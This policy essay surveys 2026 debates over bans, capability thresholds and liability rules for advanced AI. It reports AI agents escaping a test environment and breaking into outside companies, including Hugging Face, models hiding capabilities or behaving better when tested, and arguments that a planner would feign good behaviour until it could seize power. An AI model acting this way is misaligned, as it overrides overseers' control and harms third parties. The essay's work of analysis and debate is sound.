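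Parliament had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on its general principles, for 13 November, but MPs probably never reached it. Six days later Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, opened a separate debate on the risks of advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems, which could not be right if members had debated Sobel's bill the week before. Lake called for limits on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems.

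### Why the British government refused

The government told the bill's supporters that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers have explained their caution several times, in some cases before the bill existed. In a written answer in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, agreed that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but pointed out that AI was already regulated (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked in January 2026 about plans for an international moratorium, Baroness Lloyd stressed what AI could do for science, public services and economic growth (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In the September statement, Narayan added that existing controls could have prevented the summer's incidents and that no country can deal with the risks alone.

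Sobel answers that controls that work on present systems may not work on a superintelligence. In an article for PoliticsHome, he asked what anyone would do about systems more capable than the country's best safety engineers. This is a fair reply to Narayan's point about the incidents, which involved agents that people could still contain, but it is less effective against the point about other countries.

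Sobel has also proposed an emergency shutdown power, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his view that the gap between the threat and the country's preparations is "untenable". He concedes that the power has limits. A shutdown order works only if people can find the system and cut it off before it copies itself to computers abroad. The order could be very useful against a runaway agent of today's kind. Sobel also wants a ban because a shutdown order against a superintelligence would face the same problem as every other attempt to correct it.

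The government's position has shifted since September, but it has not backed a ban. When the bill appeared, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. On 30 November, Burnham read a committee of MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

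According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister then proposed four principles for international discussion: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Someone could accept all four and still want a ban. Independent checks are useful only if outside experts can tell whether a developer has its system under control, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell this for the most capable agents.

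### If other countries carry on

A British ban would do little by itself to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because most of the leading AI companies are American and a developer in Britain could move its researchers abroad and rent computers there. ControlAI acknowledges this and presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. A government that has already accepted a restriction is in a better position to ask others to accept it. It is hard to say how much better, and a rival might take advantage of the restriction.

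An American ban would stop much more of the work, so its opponents worry more about rivals. If the United States stopped and China did not, China might gain a decisive military and economic lead. Supporters reply that nobody can control a superintelligence, so the first country to build one would lose power to it along with everyone else. The reply is good if its premise is true, but rival governments also have to believe that premise. A government that put the chance of losing control at one in ten, and the chance of dominating the world at nine in ten, might take the risk.

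An agreement could rely on inspection instead of trust. ControlAI has asked Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, borrowing a phrase from nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Training the largest AI models would be harder to hide than a laboratory growing bacteria, at least for now, because it takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. But as developers find more efficient methods, they need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, so an agreement that relied on watching the largest sites would gradually miss more of the training it was meant to detect.

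A company could also continue the work secretly within the country by keeping its strongest system for internal use. Both bills cover development as well as deployment, so such a system would still be illegal. Enforcing the bills in such cases would take inspectors inside the companies or employees willing to report their employers.

The objection is therefore strong against relying on a national ban alone, but much weaker against a ban that several leading countries adopt together. Narayan's remark that no country can act alone is as good a reason to negotiate a treaty as to reject Sobel's bill. A legislature could also delay the start of its ban until rival states had passed their own, though that might take a long time.

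### What people would give up

A ban would also delay or prevent whatever good a superintelligence could do. Sobel accepts that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but argues that superintelligence differs from the tools that would bring them. How much people would lose depends on how many of those benefits need a superintelligence, which nobody knows. Burnham expects AI to bring very large gains in fields such as health research within the next decade, and some of those gains should not require superintelligence.

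The restrictions on systems short of superintelligence could do more harm in the near term than the ban itself. An AI system that automates AI research is also likely to be good at ordinary programming and science, so limits on precursors would probably restrict useful products. The American pause is broader still. Companies could not develop more advanced systems, even ones nowhere near superintelligence, until a federal department had been set up and had written its first rules, which could take years.

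A delayed cure may come too late for someone with a fatal disease. The campaigners' best answer is that later generations could still enjoy a postponed benefit but could not recover control once it was lost. This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but it does not help today's patients, and its strength depends on how likely disaster is. Even people inside the companies disagree about that. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the American bill, told reporters that catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who also supports the bill, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and that this was reason enough not to gamble.

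Lawmakers who accept the danger but think a full ban would give up too much could pause only self-improving AI. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Such a moratorium would block Good's intelligence explosion while leaving developers free to improve their systems by other means.

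## The case for rules now that tighten as capability grows

A moratorium like the one California legislators have proposed stops an activity on a fixed day, whatever AI systems can do by then. Other people want restrictions to depend on measured capability, with light duties for developers while their models are weak and heavier ones once tests show the models could do serious damage. Supporters admit they don't know when a dangerous capability will appear, but they want the law to settle now what must happen when it does.

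### How a test result triggers a duty

Someone first measures what a model can do, usually by giving it tasks related to a particular danger. They compare the result with a threshold, a level of capability chosen in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, a legal duty takes effect.

To address the danger of automated AI research, a law could base its requirements on whether a model, when tested, solves problems that would take a skilled researcher a day, a week or a month. If it solves only the day-long problems, its developer might just have to report the results. If it solves the week-long ones, outside testers might have to check the results and the developer's safeguards. If it solves the month-long ones, the law might require a delay before anyone uses it to build its successor, and a regulator could refuse to let the developer continue if the safeguards were too weak. These levels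 are invented, but reporting, outside testing, delay and refusal all appear in real laws or proposals.

Unlike a ban, a threshold rule lets a developer at the highest capability level go ahead if its safeguards are good enough, so lawmakers can adopt the rule without being sure that the system would be a disaster. If the capability arrives decades later than expected, the strict duties don't apply until then, and the rule costs little beyond the testing in the meantime.

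A legislature that waits for harm starts drafting after someone has been hurt. A threshold rule is written in advance and takes effect when a test shows that an AI system has reached a set capability, which may be months before any harm. This advantage depends on having a test that people trust. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a framework proposed by OpenAI, argues that some of the framework's most important duties, such as evaluations for severe risks, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI had not stated. If a legislature sets a threshold before anyone can measure the capability, the duty may never take effect.

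### Why Amodei stopped asking only for transparency

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for rules of this kind in three essays in 2026. These rules would bind his own company and its rivals, so he has a commercial interest in their design.

Amodei (2026) explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had previously asked for so little regulation. In 2023 and 2024 the company knew that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore supported measures that kept options open, such as export controls on chips and laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and report serious incidents. Legislators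 could later use that evidence to write more precise rules.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found and exploited flaws in widely used software. Some had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He now wanted AI regulated like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to design them yet, for the same reason he had not wanted detailed rules in 2024.

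Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for developers to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but he feared, without giving a calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that strayed as far from its developers' intentions could take over the entire internet.

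He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause because studying the models of 2023 to learn how advanced AI might misbehave would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the danger.

On 30 November he set out what he wanted legislatures to enact. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

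- A company must assess the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models.
- Outside evaluators must have roughly the access of an employee inside each company, as bank supervisors do.
- A company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
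- The government may block the training or use of a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

In June the government's power to block applied to releases. In November it extended to training runs. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) compared this extended power to a licence to train. The change makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before a rule that applied only at release would have taken effect.

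### How much time a delay would buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of these principles but thinks they would slow development too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of the waiting period if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model. In the median case, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are highly uncertain, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Amodei proposes that a regulator could lengthen the wait, but it would have to become several times longer to gain even a year.

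They also disagree about what to measure. Lifland would limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei had considered such limits in September, but by November he preferred capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making their models safer. A computing limit restricts careful and careless companies equally, but an inspector can measure computing power without judging whether a model is safe. Lifland thinks the government should be able to block models, but expects disputes over its decisions because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

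Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes people can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he repeats his comparison to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He argues that slowing to 50 is no use because the driver doesn't know where the edge is. The comparison is apt if nobody can see the danger coming. Threshold rules assume that tests can give at least some warning, so anyone convinced by the reasons for distrusting those tests should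 side with Häggström.

### Preparing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, between Amodei's first two essays, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, though not to slow it immediately. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 a day later.

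OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying that AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that companies and governments would have to cooperate, and that without groundwork they would either fail or have to use much worse methods. For example, a country that wanted to slow down would need a way to check that its rivals had slowed down too, and engineers might take years to develop one. The letter isn't binding, but it shows that many people whose work a slowdown would interrupt want governments to be able to impose one.

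MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that people should leave some problems until a superintelligence can help, because it could solve them better than people can. But they argue that people should prepare now for a problem if it will arise before that help is available, or if some opportunity to solve it will disappear before then.

Drug discovery can often wait. If AI will soon find candidate drugs much faster than people can, extra searching by hand helps only patients who need treatment in the meantime. But the United States and China would have to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before either builds it. While neither knows who will be first, each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, so it will be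 too late for a superintelligence to help negotiate the deal.

The test assumes that the superintelligence will be willing to help. Loss of control is therefore an especially poor problem to put off, because if the safeguards fail, there will be no helpful system to repair them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about the sharing agreement also applies to threshold rules. Companies may accept a rule that could stop the leader while none of them knows who that will be. A company about to cross the threshold has much more reason to oppose it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that new institutions can take years to set up. A legislature that followed their test would create the inspectors and the blocking power early, and leave details that depend on the technology until later.

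### What the law already requires

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, but none of them goes as far as Amodei's November proposal.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The company, subject to review by the EU's AI Office | The company | The company |
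| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Strongest sanction | Withdrawal of the model; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks developers must address.

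A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter must examine the risk of loss of control, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The company must also define tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and estimate when a model will reach it. It may continue only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is close to the mechanism described above, except that the company chooses the thresholds and makes the first judgement.

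Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The break-in became public twelve days before the new powers took effect, so it did not test them, but it does show how much a regulator depends on companies to report promptly.

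California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The state cannot block a model for being dangerous. It can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could comply by following it.

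New York's legislature originally went further in the RAISE Act, forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version omits that prohibition and is much closer to SB 53, but it keeps a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a draft framework released with Amodei's June essay, would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what the two states require.

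No federal statute overrides these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), a second order, in June 2026, gave the government a larger role in AI safety without making tests compulsory, and Amodei wants the government to go further. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

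A future federal law could weaken the state laws or build on them. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) reports that Anthropic's June draft would let Congress override state laws only with rules at least as strict. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

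On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence that the danger has become a respectable subject within the party, but it does not show whether China would slow its own developers. The White House has meanwhile taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

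### Whom the rules would favour

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can afford legal and testing costs that would ruin a small one, so it may welcome regulation that keeps competitors out.

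Sacks had made similar accusations in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the Anthropic researcher's resignation that set off the latest calls for reform. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was becoming a panic. Researchers with no ties to the administration have also been wary. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism only days after it filed confidentially to go public.

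Thresholds answer part of this criticism. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a modest model would have few duties or none. But under Amodei's principles, a start-up that caught up with the leaders would have to comply in full just as it began to threaten their position. The waiting period, by contrast, would restrict whichever company had the most capable model and give the others time to catch up. A market leader whose only aim was to keep competitors out would have little reason to want that.

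The companies' influence over the tests is a more serious worry. Large companies employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and an agency that relied on their advice might adopt tests that suited the companies. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to have no financial ties to the company they evaluate, and it requires a system for assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient. Congress could adopt those safeguards while rejecting other parts of the draft. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes roughly this position. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

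Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, but the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stopped for long could lose its place without making the others any safer. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they could break competition law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

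### What a threshold can miss

A threshold fails if a dangerous model scores below it. Models that recognise a test may behave better than they otherwise would, and some may hide what they can do. Even an accurate score can go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more from a finished model, such as giving it better tools or more time to reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that such methods improve efficiency threefold each year. At that rate, a model could perform after six months as though its developer had trained it with about 1.7 times the computing power, and it could cross a threshold without any further training.

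Regulators can respond by setting the threshold some way below the dangerous level and repeating the tests. Anthropic's draft would require a new risk report at least every six months, and Amodei's first principle adds an assessment whenever a company starts to use a new frontier model internally. A wider margin would also cover more models that are harmless, and their developers would bear the cost.

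Tests of a single model can miss what many copies do together. Amodei wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted as a collective and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Testers who had examined only one agent might have missed all of this. They can also test groups, but a group can behave in many more ways than one agent.

If a law lists the dangers it covers, a danger missing from the list triggers no duty. Amodei's June proposal limited the government's power to four risks so that officials could not use it to punish companies they disliked. The same limit would have stopped them from blocking a model that was dangerous in some other way. A legislature can add a general power to act against unforeseen risks, but the broader that power is, the easier it is to abuse.

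### Promises that companies can withdraw

AI companies used thresholds before legislatures did. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. Critics cited the decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. Such a promise becomes harder to keep as the threshold gets closer, especially if competitors have not made the same promise.

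Anthropic's latest measures are also voluntary. The company will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to make future models more capable, and it has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, but Amodei describes the measures as experiments. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the training postponement would delay it by two or three days.

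Anthropic's record is a good reason to turn such promises into law, as Amodei now proposes. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for shared limits on AI capability, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in enforcing them.

Legislators can also weaken or delay their own rules. New York removed the RAISE Act's strictest rule before the law took effect. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gave the EU more time.

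Lawmakers can make it harder to back away from a strict duty by having it start automatically, so that a company must persuade a regulator to lift it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would largely work this way, because it would begin as soon as a company had a much more capable model. But the blocking power he proposes would take effect only if an agency decided to use it against a company that was probably lobbying hard to continue.

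## The case for regulating harms once they have been shown

Critics of early rules think an agency should be able to block a model only after someone has shown that such models do harm. Few of them think AI is harmless, but they doubt that legislators can describe its dangers in advance. They also expect AI to spread slowly enough for legislators to learn from what goes wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case for this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they do not accept that people will therefore lose control of it.

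### Why slow adoption would help

Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations change how they work to use those products. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without speeding up the last. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before they gained much from it.

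Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

In a September 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

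If harms build up gradually, the law can learn from the early cases. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. In the first decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. That began to change in 1916, when New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to a driver injured when a wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The court could rule on an actual injury without having to predict everything cars might one day do.

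But some harms can occur before AI is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They had also expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, and much less from developing it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that even if AI's first effects are gradual, later ones may not be.

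### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An AI model might be able to work out how to move a bank's money, but it has no power over that money until it gets access to the accounts. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

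On this view, people can prevent a disaster either by stopping a capable system from gaining power or by trying to ensure that a powerful system uses its power well. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first is hopeless and work on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first. They would give each system only the access it needs for its task, monitor it, and make its actions reversible where possible. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

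The disagreement is about whether a very capable system could take power that nobody gave it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a long-term planner would have reason to behave well until it could take that power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

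The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against them, because the agents used their hacking ability to get access that nobody had granted. They would expect better security to fix this kind of failure, though security that stops today's agents might not hold against a much more capable system.

### How early rules can go wrong

An early rule can miss its target because legislators have to guess which categories will matter. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after the technology changed. In another example, from Narayanan and Kapoor, a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" may impose the same duties on a program that decides claims and one that merely reads scanned forms.

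Early rules can also block useful products. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued in response to the Sanders–Casar bill that AI's benefits are already tangible "while many of the most dire risks remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). He said that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. He wants Congress to strengthen safety research and testing while development continues.

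Del Schlangen objected more generally in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Developers could therefore go to prison without having hurt anyone. But the law often punishes people for creating a danger, as it does with drunk driving. Legislators can justify that ban with plenty of evidence about drunk drivers. The objection is therefore strongest if the danger of superintelligence is doubtful.

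Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and causes a disaster, is a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the matter. They also argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of catastrophic misalignment, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But the asteroid example is reassuring because astronomers could measure its path years before it might arrive. If research into AI takes longer than building the dangerous system, waiting for an answer is also risky.

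Governments may be slow to lift restrictions on a technology. The United States imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed a back door into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI controls would keep expanding, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. As cheaper methods spread, a government determined to contain dangerous capabilities would have to restrict openly available models, and perhaps the publication of research.

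Dean Ball opposes imposing safety and security standards on AI models for now because he doubts that policymakers are yet able to design them well. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he acknowledges that the leading companies' models are currently subject to no such standards and that the public relies on faith in those companies.

### The Trump administration's position

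President Trump has given simpler reasons for holding back on regulation. In September 2026 he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, and did not want to lose the American lead over China. He also called AI insiders' warnings a "HOAX", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

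On 29 September Trump announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. The companies would police themselves (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A week later, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a new "super intelligence" task force that had to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. Some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, are pursuing their own AI rules.

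Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion to the administration about restricting models, but they want much more from government than the administration has offered. They want government to collect reports of failures, protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts and require developers of high-stakes systems to be open about those systems. Legislators would have to pass some of these measures before a disaster, since a government that waits for evidence needs a way to collect it. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

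### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative to restricting AI is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has dangerous capabilities. Nonproliferation can fail all at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one. It can also leave many products relying on the same few permitted models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses that model.

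When worms began to spread through the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their operating systems, issued patches faster and paid people to report flaws. Programmers also developed fuzzers, which search for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws better than any unaided person, and attackers could download them freely, but fuzzing became mainly a defensive tool. The transition was painful, and for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline.

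The same approach could reduce the danger from biological weapons. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can track who has dangerous materials. These defences work whether an attacker got instructions from an AI model or from a textbook, so they would be worth having even if forecasts about AI proved wrong. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, also argues that resilience should be central to national AI strategy.

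Some resilience measures would make a superintelligence harder to control. Openly available models help defenders find their own weaknesses, for example, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this conflict and would promote open models cautiously while being ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done too little. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and improving their defenses takes money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is sensible advice, but a country that doesn't follow it and has also declined to restrict AI will have neither kind of protection.

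### What the law already does when a machine hurts someone

The United States has no general AI statute, but much of its existing law applies to AI. In testimony to a House committee, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, listed civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the law of defective products as examples.

The most general remedy is a claim for negligence. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the injury. The family of Robert Williams, a Ford worker killed by an industrial robot, sued the robot's manufacturer, and in 1983 a Michigan jury awarded them $10 million. Negligence is harder to prove when the cause lies inside an AI system, because the victim can't see what the developer did wrong.

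The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

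Only individuals can claim under the directive, and mainly for death, injury and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost a customer's money. JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. The directive would not cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in either, because the victim was a company and the agents were still being tested.

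The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei discuss the gaps this left, including who is responsible for harm during testing. Members of the European Parliament are split over reviving the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member's reply to those who fear it would hurt innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

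Machine-safety law applies before anyone gets hurt. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including those from behaviour it may learn later. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body may have to check that function before the machine goes on sale.

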